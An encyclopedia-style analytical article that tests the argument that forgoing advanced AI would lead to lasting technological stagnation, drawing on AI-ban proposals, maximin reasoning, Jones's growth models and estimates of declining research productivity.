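# Technological stagnation as the worst case of forgoing advanced AI

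## The claim that refusing advanced AI leads to stagnation

Technological stagnation is a long period in which technology, and the living standards that depend on it, improve slowly or not at all. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that humanity would face such a period, or something worse, if it refused to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work, including research. In a 2023 summary of a debate about pausing AI development, the American blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he expected the future to be "short and grim" if AI never arrived.

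He thought people would most likely kill themselves with pathogens engineered through synthetic biology. Failing that, he expected slower processes to impoverish the world and speed the decay of its institutions. These were technological and economic stagnation, rising totalitarianism, illiberalism and mob rule, a collapse of fertility, and "dysgenics", a supposed worsening of inherited traits such as intelligence from one generation to the next. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. Without AI, he saw a better than even chance that people end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years.

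The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 20% covers the destruction of the world, while the 50% combines extinction with national misery of a kind that countries have lived through. Alexander did not say how much of the 50% he attributed to stagnation. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of social collapse, and he did not conclude that AI developers should hurry. The slow trends worried him little, since they would take a few generations to reach a crisis and he expected some new technology to disrupt them well before then. He worried instead about a world that bans every technology able to do so. Besides AI, he could name only genetic enhancement, which he considered even easier to ban.

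Readers objected that the evidence Alexander linked to was thin. One piece was about progress slowing, which is far from progress reversing. Another was about "cost disease", the tendency of services such as teaching to become more expensive when other industries become more productive, but this has coexisted with two centuries of growth. In a third, Alexander himself had argued that world population would still be growing slightly in 2100 and that any genetic decline in intelligence would be very small.

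Peter Thiel, the investor who cofounded PayPal and Palantir, came to a similar view from the history of technology. He explained it in a June 2025 New York Times interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, long extracts of which are reprinted in the blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025). Thiel said that change kept accelerating from 1750 to 1970, as ships, railways, cars and planes all got faster, up to the Concorde and the Apollo missions. After that, he said, progress slowed in most areas outside computing, though its speed "wasn't zero". But he told Douthat that the alternative to trying AI "is total stagnation", a remark that appears in Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*.

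Thiel also argues that stagnation would be dangerous. He defines the middle class as the people who expect their children to do better than themselves. He thinks Western institutions depend on growth and that society "unravels" once that expectation fails, although he allowed that some static, feudal order might be possible. *EA as Antichrist*, which explains his views to effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), collects related passages. When the total stock of goods stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, and Thiel expects politics to then become autocratic and later totalitarian. He accepts that new technologies are dangerous but thinks a society with zero growth is more dangerous.

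Thiel is much less confident that AI would solve the problem. In 2025 he guessed that AI was about as big as the internet was in the late 1990s, which he estimated had added perhaps one percentage point to yearly growth for ten or fifteen years. He was "not sure it's enough to really end the stagnation". He suspects that the world has always had plenty of clever people and that conformist institutions held them back. If so, adding machine intelligence would not remove the obstacle. Others dispute the diagnosis of stagnation. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a reply to the interview, argues that Thiel takes a narrow and romantic view of progress and overlooks how small advances combine into large ones.

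### The premises

Neither Alexander nor Thiel laid the argument out step by step. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Research is getting harder, so that each further advance takes more researchers than the one before.
2. The supply of researchers will shrink, because people are having too few children to keep up their numbers.
3. Nothing but advanced AI makes up for the shortage.
4. The resulting plateau lasts.
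5. The plateau is bad enough to count as a worst case, on a level with a catastrophe caused by AI.

The following sections test these five premises in turn. The conclusion holds only if all five are true. Someone could accept, for example, that ideas are getting harder to find and that populations will shrink, but still reject the conclusion because they expect better schooling in poor countries or a later recovery in birth rates to offset these trends.

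Thiel's own remarks show why the cause of a slowdown matters. Asked about science funding in The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he said the inputs "have gone up a lot". If research is getting harder, one would expect rising inputs and slowing results. But Thiel partly blamed the way government bureaucratized science during the Second World War, which brought in money but created a monoculture. People can reform a bureaucracy without advanced AI. The same pattern therefore supports the first premise if research is getting harder, but weakens the third if bureaucracy is to blame.

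The third premise also depends on what technology a society would still have without advanced AI. The main proposals for a ban would let people keep using current AI (the systems in use in 2026), which already does a good deal of research work. Defenders of the premise therefore have to show that current AI is not enough to prevent stagnation and that only AI at or above human level would be.

### Slower growth, plateau, decline and collapse

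People who warn of stagnation often conflate four outcomes. Slower growth means technology and living standards keep rising, but at a lower rate. In a plateau, they stop rising for a very long time but do not fall. Decline is a lasting fall in population, technology or living standards. Collapse is a fall so fast that institutions and infrastructure break down within years or decades.

Slow growth and a plateau lead to very different outcomes over long periods. At 2% growth a year, living standards double every 35 years. At 0.5%, they double about every 139 years, which almost anyone living through it would call stagnation. Yet 0.5% annual growth sustained for a thousand years multiplies living standards nearly 150 times. On a plateau, living standards stay the same, and if they fall by 0.5% a year, they halve in about 138 years.

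In Alexander's sentence, stagnation could mean slower growth or a plateau, an impoverished world is one in decline, and the reference to Venezuela suggests a collapse. Thiel moves in a single interview from a speed that "wasn't zero" to "total stagnation" and then to a society that "unravels". Each step may be right, but each needs its own evidence. A measured fall in the rate of progress is evidence of slower growth. Predicting a plateau also requires a reason why the rate would keep falling to zero, and predicting a collapse requires a reason why people could not keep what they already have. Thiel offers a reason for collapse when he claims that institutions depend on growth, but that is a claim about politics, which figures on research output cannot settle.

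### Pausing and forgoing

Forgoing advanced AI means never building it, while a pause, even one of fifty years, delays it. People who live through a pause miss out on whatever AI would have brought them, but research resumes if the pause ends. The lasting plateau in the argument follows only if people renounce advanced AI permanently or can never end a pause.

Most people who want a ban describe something closer to a pause. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan of that year. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American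 group that has long warned of extinction from AI, and proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little less than went into several models already in use by 2025. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 top-grade AI chips would have to keep them in facilities open to inspection, and states would outlaw research that leads toward superintelligence.

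The halt is meant to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, so while it lasts it rules out advanced AI as the stagnation argument uses the term. It could last for decades, but Scher and colleagues write of superintelligence "when eventually developed" and list conditions for lifting the restrictions. These include a research field with years of success in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), a consensus on which methods work, and strong controls against misuse. They concede that the plan forgoes useful AI capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They do not list a stalled civilization among the drawbacks, which is consistent with their expecting the halt to end.

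Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the same institute, take a harder line in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for a global ban that also covers the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and research on better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that they want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence could help the world through the transition. On this account, even the best-known advocates of a ban do not want to forgo advanced AI permanently.

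On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further by introducing a bill in the US Congress that would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That includes human-level AI, so the permanent prohibition amounts to forgoing advanced AI almost exactly as defined here. The bill would also make it US policy to prevent such systems anywhere in the world.

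A separate part of the same bill is a true pause, covering systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) states that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The Associated Press story *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. One of the bill's supporters, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, limited his endorsement in time, calling a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

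In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to seek an international agreement through the country's G20 presidency. The government declined to support the bill.

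A pause could still become a renunciation without anyone choosing it. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate Alexander summarized, pointed to moratoria that began as temporary and became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. He thought an indefinite halt to AI would probably require something like a global police state. Alexander also found such a halt hard to imagine. When he entered drastic limits on computing power into an online forecasting tool, he could delay the projected arrival of advanced AI only from 2040 to 2070. The one exception he allowed was that regulation might slow hardware and algorithms so much that civilization loses its ability to advance before AI arrives.

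A conditional ban can also become permanent if nobody ever meets the condition for lifting it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, told Alexander that she and others want one long enough for alignment research to succeed, or one in which people at least stay alive if alignment turns out to be impossible. If it is impossible, the pause has no end. And if the first two premises of the stagnation argument are true, alignment research will also slow as researchers grow scarce and problems get harder, which will delay the point at which anyone could safely lift the ban.

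A ban on advanced AI would become harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. Ten years of unhindered research at that pace would cut it by a factor of about 59,000, and ordinary computers would eventually be enough. This is why their treaty restricts research as well as chips. A plateau caused by forgoing AI would therefore last only as long as governments enforced the ban everywhere, even as violating it took less and less computation.

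### Maximin

The fifth premise, that a plateau is bad enough to count as a worst case, introduces maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Under maximin, one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If v(a, s) is the value of option a when the world is in state s, one picks the a that maximizes min over s of v(a, s).

The simplest version of the choice about AI has two rows. The values are invented for illustration.

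| Option | If AI goes well | If AI goes badly | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI | Flourishing (1,000) | Extinction (0) | 0 |
| Abstain | Plateau (10) | Plateau (10) | 10 |

A person who follows maximin abstains, because the worst outcome of abstaining is worth 10 and extinction is worth 0. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the choice is the same whether the chance of extinction is one in two or one in a million. With the same numbers, someone who maximizes expected value would build advanced AI as long as the chance of extinction, p, is below 99%, since (1 − p) × 1,000 is then more than 10.

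Maximin thus seems to support a ban. Proponents of the stagnation argument dispute this by revising the second row, which covers abstaining. They can argue that a permanent plateau is worth far less than it seems, perhaps no more than extinction, or that abstaining can lead to something worse than a plateau. Bostrom holds that there is no risk-free baseline, since a world without superintelligence stays exposed to other dangers. Engineered pathogens, which Alexander lists first, are one of them. If they could kill everyone, the second row also contains a zero, and the two options tie.

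## Growth models: what happens when the number of researchers stops growing

Economists attribute lasting growth in living standards mostly to new ideas, including inventions, designs, methods and software. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. For example, a million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program, whose code only has to be written once. Paul Romer based a growth model on nonrivalry in 1990 and won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2018.

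In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) uses the example of a factory to explain how ideas raise income. A firm that wants to double its output can build a second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers, and reuse the blueprint. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output even if the ideas stay the same, and better ideas raise it further. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. Since people find ideas, more people searching means more ideas for everyone, wherever the searchers live. Luxembourg's growth, for example, also comes from ideas found by researchers in other countries.

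### The semi-endogenous growth model

Jones's model belongs to a family that economists call semi-endogenous growth models. At its centre is an equation for the growth rate of technology, A:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here N is the number of people doing research and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and if λ is 0.75, doubling them raises it by only 68%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and technology has doubled, the same number of researchers produces one eighth of the earlier growth rate. The first premise of the stagnation argument, that research is getting harder, means that β is greater than zero. Jones mostly uses a β of 3 with a λ of 1, or a β of 2 with a λ of 0.75, based on measurements that the next section examines.

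For technology to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant. That requires N^λ to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, N^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at rate g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn / β

If λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology grows by a third of a percent a year. Moving more people into research speeds up growth for a while and leaves technology permanently higher, but growth then returns to the rate in the formula. The share of people doing research eventually has to level off, so in the long run n equals the population growth rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds machines and buildings to the model and finds that growth remains proportional to n. Human biology limits how fast a population can grow, so the model also implies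 an upper limit on economic growth.

If the number of researchers stays constant, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero, but technology keeps improving ever more slowly, with no upper limit. With a β of 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, growth falls to 0.25% after a century and to about 0.03% after a thousand years. By then technology stands at 3.1 times its starting level.

### The Empty Planet

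A shrinking population leads to a true plateau. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, assumes that everyone can come up with ideas while working, so that N is the whole population, and lets it shrink at a constant rate η. After t years it has fallen to N0 × e^(−ηt), where N0 is its starting size. Putting this into the equation and adding up all the growth from the start gives

A = A0 × [1 + (β g0 / (λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

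where A0 is the starting level of technology and g0 its starting growth rate. As the years pass, the term e^(−ληt) shrinks to nothing, and technology approaches a ceiling:

A* = A0 × (1 + β g0 / (λη))^(1/β)

The table applies the formula to several cases, in all of which technology initially grows by 1% a year. The last column shows how long technology takes to complete half of its remaining rise.

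| β | λ | Population decline per year | Ceiling (today = 1) | Years to half the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 1.59 | 49 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.91 | 86 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1% | 1.91 | 73 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5% | 2.52 | 133 |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 2.72 | 97 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 7.39 | 252 |

Jones's calibration uses a 1% decline and puts long-run income 60 to 90% above today's, which matches the first and third rows. He also quotes half-lives of 85 to 133 years, but his formula gives those only for a 0.5% decline. At 1% it gives 49 to 73 years, so the slowdown would arrive sooner than his text implies.

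The ceiling exists because a population that shrinks forever can do only a finite amount of research. With a λ of 1 and a decline of 1% a year, all future generations together do as much research as today's population would do in 100 years. With a decline of 0.5% a year, they do 200 years' worth.

In the model, income per person rises in step with technology, so with a β of 3 and a population decline of 1% a year, it levels off 59% above today's level. That gain is small by historical standards, about what 46 years of growth at 1% would bring. Meanwhile, a population of eight billion shrinking by 1% a year falls to about 400 million after three centuries and to fewer than 400,000 after a thousand years. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. The model doesn't include a minimum viable population or account for cities and industries that stop working when too few people are left to run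 them.

The last two rows of the table, where β is zero, describe the older "fully endogenous" models, such as Romer's, in which research does not get harder and a constant population produces steady growth forever. Technology reaches a ceiling in these models too if the population keeps shrinking. A permanently falling population is therefore enough to cause a plateau, and the first premise only affects how high the plateau is. Halving the rate of decline in the β = 0 case raises the ceiling from 2.7 to 7.4 times today's level.

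These results all assume that the population falls at a constant rate forever. In slides for a June 2022 talk, Jones called his result "not a prediction but rather a study of one force". If the decline stops at any level, the ceiling disappears. Suppose the population shrinks by 1% a year for a century, to 37% of its starting size, and then holds steady. With a β of 3 and a λ of 1, technology would be growing by only 0.13% a year at that point, but a thousand years later it would reach 2.4 times today's level. If the population had kept shrinking, technology would have stopped at 1.59 times today's level.

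The model also leaves out forgetting. A cannot fall, so the model can produce slower growth or a plateau but never a loss of technology. Jones points out that if knowledge were lost at a constant rate, living standards would decline as the population fell. He leaves this out of his main model and suggests that modern ways of storing knowledge may keep working.

Jones considers it unrealistic that a shrinking population would grow rich on the machines, buildings and land left behind, as happens in some models. Equipment wears out at 3 to 5% a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1%, so the stock of machines falls along with the number of people. Land and minerals last, but if people cannot easily substitute land for labour, even unlimited land per person raises income by only a limited amount.

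### Why good policy can come too late

In the second half of the same paper, Jones lets people choose how many children to have. Parents in the model value their children but ignore the ideas those children might later contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. Jones compares their choices with those of an imaginary planner who takes the ideas into account.

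In Jones's calibration, β is 2, λ is 0.75, parents spend 12.5% of their time raising children, and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year. The planner would have parents spend 46% of their time raising children. The population would then grow forever by 1.16% a year, and income per person by 0.43% a year. Jones calls this outcome the Expanding Cosmos.

The planner does not always choose the Expanding Cosmos, however. As the population falls and knowledge accumulates, new ideas become few compared with the existing stock, so the ideas an extra child would bring are worth less. Eventually they no longer justify the time it takes to raise the child. In Jones's calibration, this happens when technology is growing by about 0.1% a year. A society that adopts the planner's policy while growth is still 1%, or even 0.25%, reaches the Expanding Cosmos. If it waits until growth is below 0.1%, even the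 planner's best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

Jones does not say how many years that leaves, but his equations let us estimate it. If technology starts out growing by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, society reaches the turning point after about 240 years, when the population has fallen by 70%. On these numbers, society could still fall into the trap, but several generations would have time to notice and respond.

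People in the model could escape this trap at any time by having enough children for growth to pick up again. After the turning point they don't, because having more children would no longer raise welfare as the planner measures it, with the future discounted by about 1.1% a year. A society that cared more about its distant descendants might still choose to grow. But when Jones assumes that extra income loses its value somewhat faster than in his main case, the planner heads for the Empty Planet from the start, unless ideas matter considerably more to the economy than he estimates.

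### Where past growth came from

If long-run growth depends only on population, one might expect population to explain most of the growth of the past. It doesn't. Jones splits up the roughly 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s as follows:

| Source | Percentage points per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
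| More schooling | 0.5 | Working lives are finite |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 | Gains end once nothing is misused |
| Population growth | 0.3 | None while the population grows |
| Rising share of people in paid work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |

The third row covers changes such as the opening of the professions to women and Black Americans. Every source except population growth must eventually run out. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) attributes about 85% of growth to these exhaustible sources, and without them growth would drop from 2% to about 0.3% a year. Schooling may already have stopped contributing. Americans gained nearly one year of education per decade during the twentieth century, but graduation rates have been flat since the 1990s.

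The accounting thus supports a forecast of slower growth even if the population keeps rising. The timing depends heavily on β. Jones considers an economy whose technology grows by 2% a year and whose long-run rate is 1%. Growth falls halfway, to 1.5%, in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years if β is 0.2, the value he reports for computer chips.

Some of the figures in the table are rough. Jones says he "pencilled in" the 0.3 points for better use of people and resources. The two sources of new ideas, population growth and the rising share of researchers, together contributed about 1 point a year. He had no independent way to separate them, so he assumed that λ/β, which determines how strongly the number of researchers affects technology, is one third. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the exercise by Jones and John Fernald, arrived at a similar 0.38 by dividing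 1.6% growth in technology by 4.2% growth in research effort. But studies of migration have found much higher values, including 0.89 in a study of Germans who resettled in West Germany after the Second World War. At that value, population growth of 1% a year would account for nearly the whole point, and long-run growth would be about 0.9% instead of 0.3%. Jones suspects that such studies overstate the effect, because some of a region's gains come at the expense of other regions.

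The share of researchers is also far from its limit. By official counts the world has fewer than 10 million researchers among more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. If the share rose by 2% a year, as it did in Jones's accounting, the number of researchers would keep growing even if the population shrank by 1% a year. After 115 years the share would be ten times today's, but still only about one in a hundred. So far, growth in research employment has slowed but not stopped. In the rich countries of the OECD, research employment grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. With China and Russia included, the slowdown since the 1990s is slight, from 3.2% to 3.0%.

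More researchers would delay and raise the plateau, but would not prevent it if the population kept falling. In the case with a ceiling of 1.59, tripling the number of researchers at the start raises the ceiling to 2.15.

### Education as a second engine

The main challenge to the Empty Planet comes from economists who think better-educated people could make up for fewer people. *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?* (Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira, 2022) replaces the number of people in Jones's equations with total human capital, which is the number of people multiplied by their average skill. In this model, skill per person grows at a constant rate, which is slightly higher when the population is falling because smaller classes help children learn.

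If skill per person grows faster than the population shrinks, total human capital keeps rising and technology improves forever. Otherwise, technology reaches a ceiling, but income per person keeps growing because each worker becomes more skilled. Boikos and colleagues put the growth of skill at 0.534% a year, the US average over 70 years. For a population shrinking by 1% a year and a β of 3, they find that technology stops at 2.19 times its present level while income per person continues to grow by 0.534% a year.

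This result requires skill to grow at a constant rate forever, an assumption Jones considered and rejected. Suppose that the skill people gain from a year of study depends on existing skill raised to some power ψ. If ψ is below 1, a fixed number of school years eventually brings each generation to the same high level, and skill stops rising. Skill can grow at a steady rate forever only if ψ is exactly 1. A child whose parents have twice as much human capital would then have to learn twice as much per hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. The assumption also implies that growth should have accelerated as schooling expanded in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

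Another problem with the 0.534% figure is that it comes from a period when Americans were spending more and more years in school, which Jones counts as a temporary source of growth. If each year of school raises productivity by about 6%, sustaining that rate through longer schooling would take about nine more years of school per century. Otherwise, schools would have to become steadily better at teaching, and Boikos and colleagues offer no evidence that they will. Their model shows that technology and living standards need not stall together, but it gives little reason to expect skill to grow indefinitely.

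Later models that include education reach mixed conclusions, which depend on the returns to education they assume. Bucci and Prettner (2025), in *Endogenous Depopulation and Economic Growth*, let parents choose between having more children and educating each one better, and find that education can sustain growth under certain conditions. In *Human capital-based growth with depopulation and class-size effects*, Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues (2025) show that slower population growth can raise or lower income growth, depending on how much students benefit from smaller classes. Yi and Zhou (2025), in *The Child Quantity-Quality Trade-Off and Endogenous R&D in Economic Growth*, also combine research with a choice between the number of children and their education, but their economy passes through a prosperous phase and an ageing phase before it stagnates.

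### Other equations and automated research

Another group of models, developed in the late 1990s, ties growth to the number of researchers per product instead of the total. Larger economies make more kinds of products, and researchers spread out among them. If the number of products shrank along with the population, the number of researchers per product would hold steady and growth could continue. These models assume that β is zero within each product line. Jones doubts this, because he and his coauthors found research getting harder for individual products such as computer chips and crops. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) describes a different exception, in which productivity and output can outpace a falling population if research has a strong enough effect on technology. Showing that the real economy meets this condition would take separate evidence.

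The assumption most relevant to AI is that only people do research. Jones examines what happens when machines take over a share a of research tasks. Better technology makes the economy richer, a richer economy can buy more machines, and the machines do more research. This feedback reduces β to β − a in the equation. If the population is growing, growth accelerates without limit once a reaches β. If β were two thirds, automating two thirds of research tasks would be enough.

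But a share cannot exceed 1, and Jones's estimate of β for the whole economy is about 3, so even complete automation of research leaves the exponent at 2. For a population shrinking by 1% a year and the same 1% starting growth as before, automating half of research raises the ceiling from 1.59 to 1.65, and automating all of it raises it to 1.73. Automation would probably also speed up research at the start, which would lift these figures, but the ceiling would remain because people still have to make the goods, including the machines that do the research, and the number of people falls every year. In Jones's model the ceiling disappears only when machines replace people in producing both ideas and goods.

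## Measurements of research productivity

To find out whether research is getting harder, economists compare how fast technology improves with how many people work on improving it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version in the American Economic Review, 2020) makes this comparison for the US economy as a whole and for computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. The β of about 3 in coauthor Charles Jones's growth models comes from this work.

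"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise the yield of a crop by 1% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 to achieve the same 1%. Research productivity has halved, even though yields are rising as fast as before.

Bloom and colleagues count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when such men earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, whether it spends the money on salaries or microscopes. Less able researchers tend to earn less, so hiring them adds less to the count. Dividing by incomes also keeps rising pay from increasing the count.

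"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technological growth across the whole economy by growth in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It takes research spending from a category in the national accounts that also includes software, music, books and films. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

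Most of that 41-fold fall comes from the rise in research effort. Even if total factor productivity had kept growing at the same rate, 23 times as many researchers would have meant a 23-fold fall. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The figure is so large because the measure sets a demanding standard, which requires 23 times as many researchers to produce 23 times the growth rate. Many growth models were built on that assumption, and Bloom and colleagues set out to test them.

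### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Figures for a whole economy could mislead if researchers were spreading out over more and more products, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual products and firms. The table shows some of their results from the 2017 version of the paper.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall | 3.4 |
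| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold fall | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold fall | 4.5 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold fall | 6.8 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold fall | – |
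| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold fall | 1.1 |

The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since 1971. Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers and found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Counting only the research most relevant to chips lowers the figure to 8, and a broader count raises it to 26.

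US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year, while research on better seeds multiplied. The measured fall in research productivity is smaller if one also counts research on pesticides and herbicides, which grew more slowly. For cotton, including that research turns the fall into a rise, the only one in the study's summary of results.

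The medical evidence is more uneven. New drug approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues divided the years of life saved by the number of scientific publications. By this measure, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then dropped. Overall, from 1975 to 2006, it fell by a factor of 1.2 if all publications on cancer count as research, and by 4.8 if only clinical trials do. Publications are a doubtful measure of effort, since scientists can write more papers without doing more research.

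Research productivity fell at more than 85% of the listed firms in the sample. The measure of new ideas here is growth in sales, stock market value or employment, all of which also depend on many other things. Young firms, for example, often grow quickly and then slow down as they mature, which would lower their measured research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. The firm data show that the pattern is widespread, but chips and crops are stronger evidence because researchers in those fields aim at something that can be counted.

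### What a β of 3 implies

Chips have the lowest positive β in the table even though their research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. This is because β measures how much harder research becomes for a given amount of progress. Bloom and colleagues estimate it by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. For chips this is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the US economy it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, which gives 3.4 in the paper's 2017 version and roughly 3 in the final one.

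With a β of 3, research effort has to rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep growth from slowing. Technology growing at 1.5% a year doubles in about 47 years, so effort would have to rise by about 4.5% a year, and it rose by 4.3%. For chips, a doubling of density requires only about 15% more researchers, but the industry went through more than twenty doublings in 43 years.

The philosopher William MacAskill uses a lower value of β, which he explains in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, his 2022 book on the ethics of the far future. Total factor productivity leaves out the growth that results when better technology leads firms to invest in more machines and buildings, so Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the calculation for MacAskill, used income per person instead. It rose 3.7-fold in the United States between 1950 and 2014, while research effort rose about 12-fold.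 This implies a β of about 2, so each doubling takes four times the research effort. MacAskill concedes that this β may be too low, since income also grew for reasons unrelated to technology, but adds that official figures may exaggerate the growth of research by missing informal work.

The choice of β makes little difference to the height of the plateau in Jones's model. If technology starts out growing by 1% a year, λ is 1 and the population shrinks by 1% a year, technology levels off at 1.55 times its present level with a β of 3.4 and at 1.73 times with a β of 2. The choice matters more for long-run growth when the population is rising. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.5% a year with a β of 2 and by 0.3% with a β of 3.4.

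Some economists object to this definition of research productivity. According to an essay published by the OECD, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields rose from about 100 bushels to about 150, the annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would conclude that ideas got harder to find, while their critics see the same effort producing the same gain every year.

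Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a convention, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. In the growth equation, β is 1 if a constant number of researchers produces a constant absolute gain each year, but the estimates for the whole economy are well above 1. If β is 3, each researcher adds a quarter as much to technology in absolute terms once it has doubled. If those estimates are right, research has become harder by the critics' definition too.

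### The 500-fold estimate

MacAskill also estimates that research productivity has fallen by a factor of at least 500 since 1800. Because nobody recorded national research spending in 1800, he estimates the decline indirectly. He starts with an estimate that productivity in England, then the technological leader, grew by about 1.7% a year between 1810 and 1870. This is within a factor of two of American productivity growth since the Second World War, so he treats growth as roughly constant. Research productivity must then have fallen by the same factor that research effort rose.

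MacAskill estimates the rise in research effort in two ways. First, he assumes that effort grew by 3% a year in the nineteenth century, a rate extrapolated from two pairs of case studies, and by 4% a year in the twentieth. Together, these rates multiply effort by about 1,000. Second, he multiplies the growth of the population able to contribute to research (at least 15-fold) by the growth in the share of people doing research (30-fold). That share rose about ninefold after 1930, according to data from Bloom and colleagues, and MacAskill assumes it rose a little more than threefold in the 130 years before that. He considers this assumption conservative given how much scientific activity expanded.

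Multiplying 15 by 30 gives 450, slightly less than the stated minimum of 500. MacAskill adds in his notes that the share of people in research may have grown as much as eightfold before 1930, which would bring the total to about 1,080. The calculation also combines American data on research with a population drawn from much of the world. It supports a fall by a factor of hundreds, perhaps around a thousand, but the figure of 500 is imprecise.

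The fall in research productivity offers a rough check on β. At growth of 1.5 to 1.7% a year, technology improved about 20- to 30-fold over two centuries. A 500-fold fall in research productivity over the same period implies a β of about 2, which agrees with the estimate from income per person.

### Patents as a measure of ideas

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth also looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of farmers who do not hear about better seeds or think them too risky to plant, so that yields would stagnate no matter how well plant breeders were doing.

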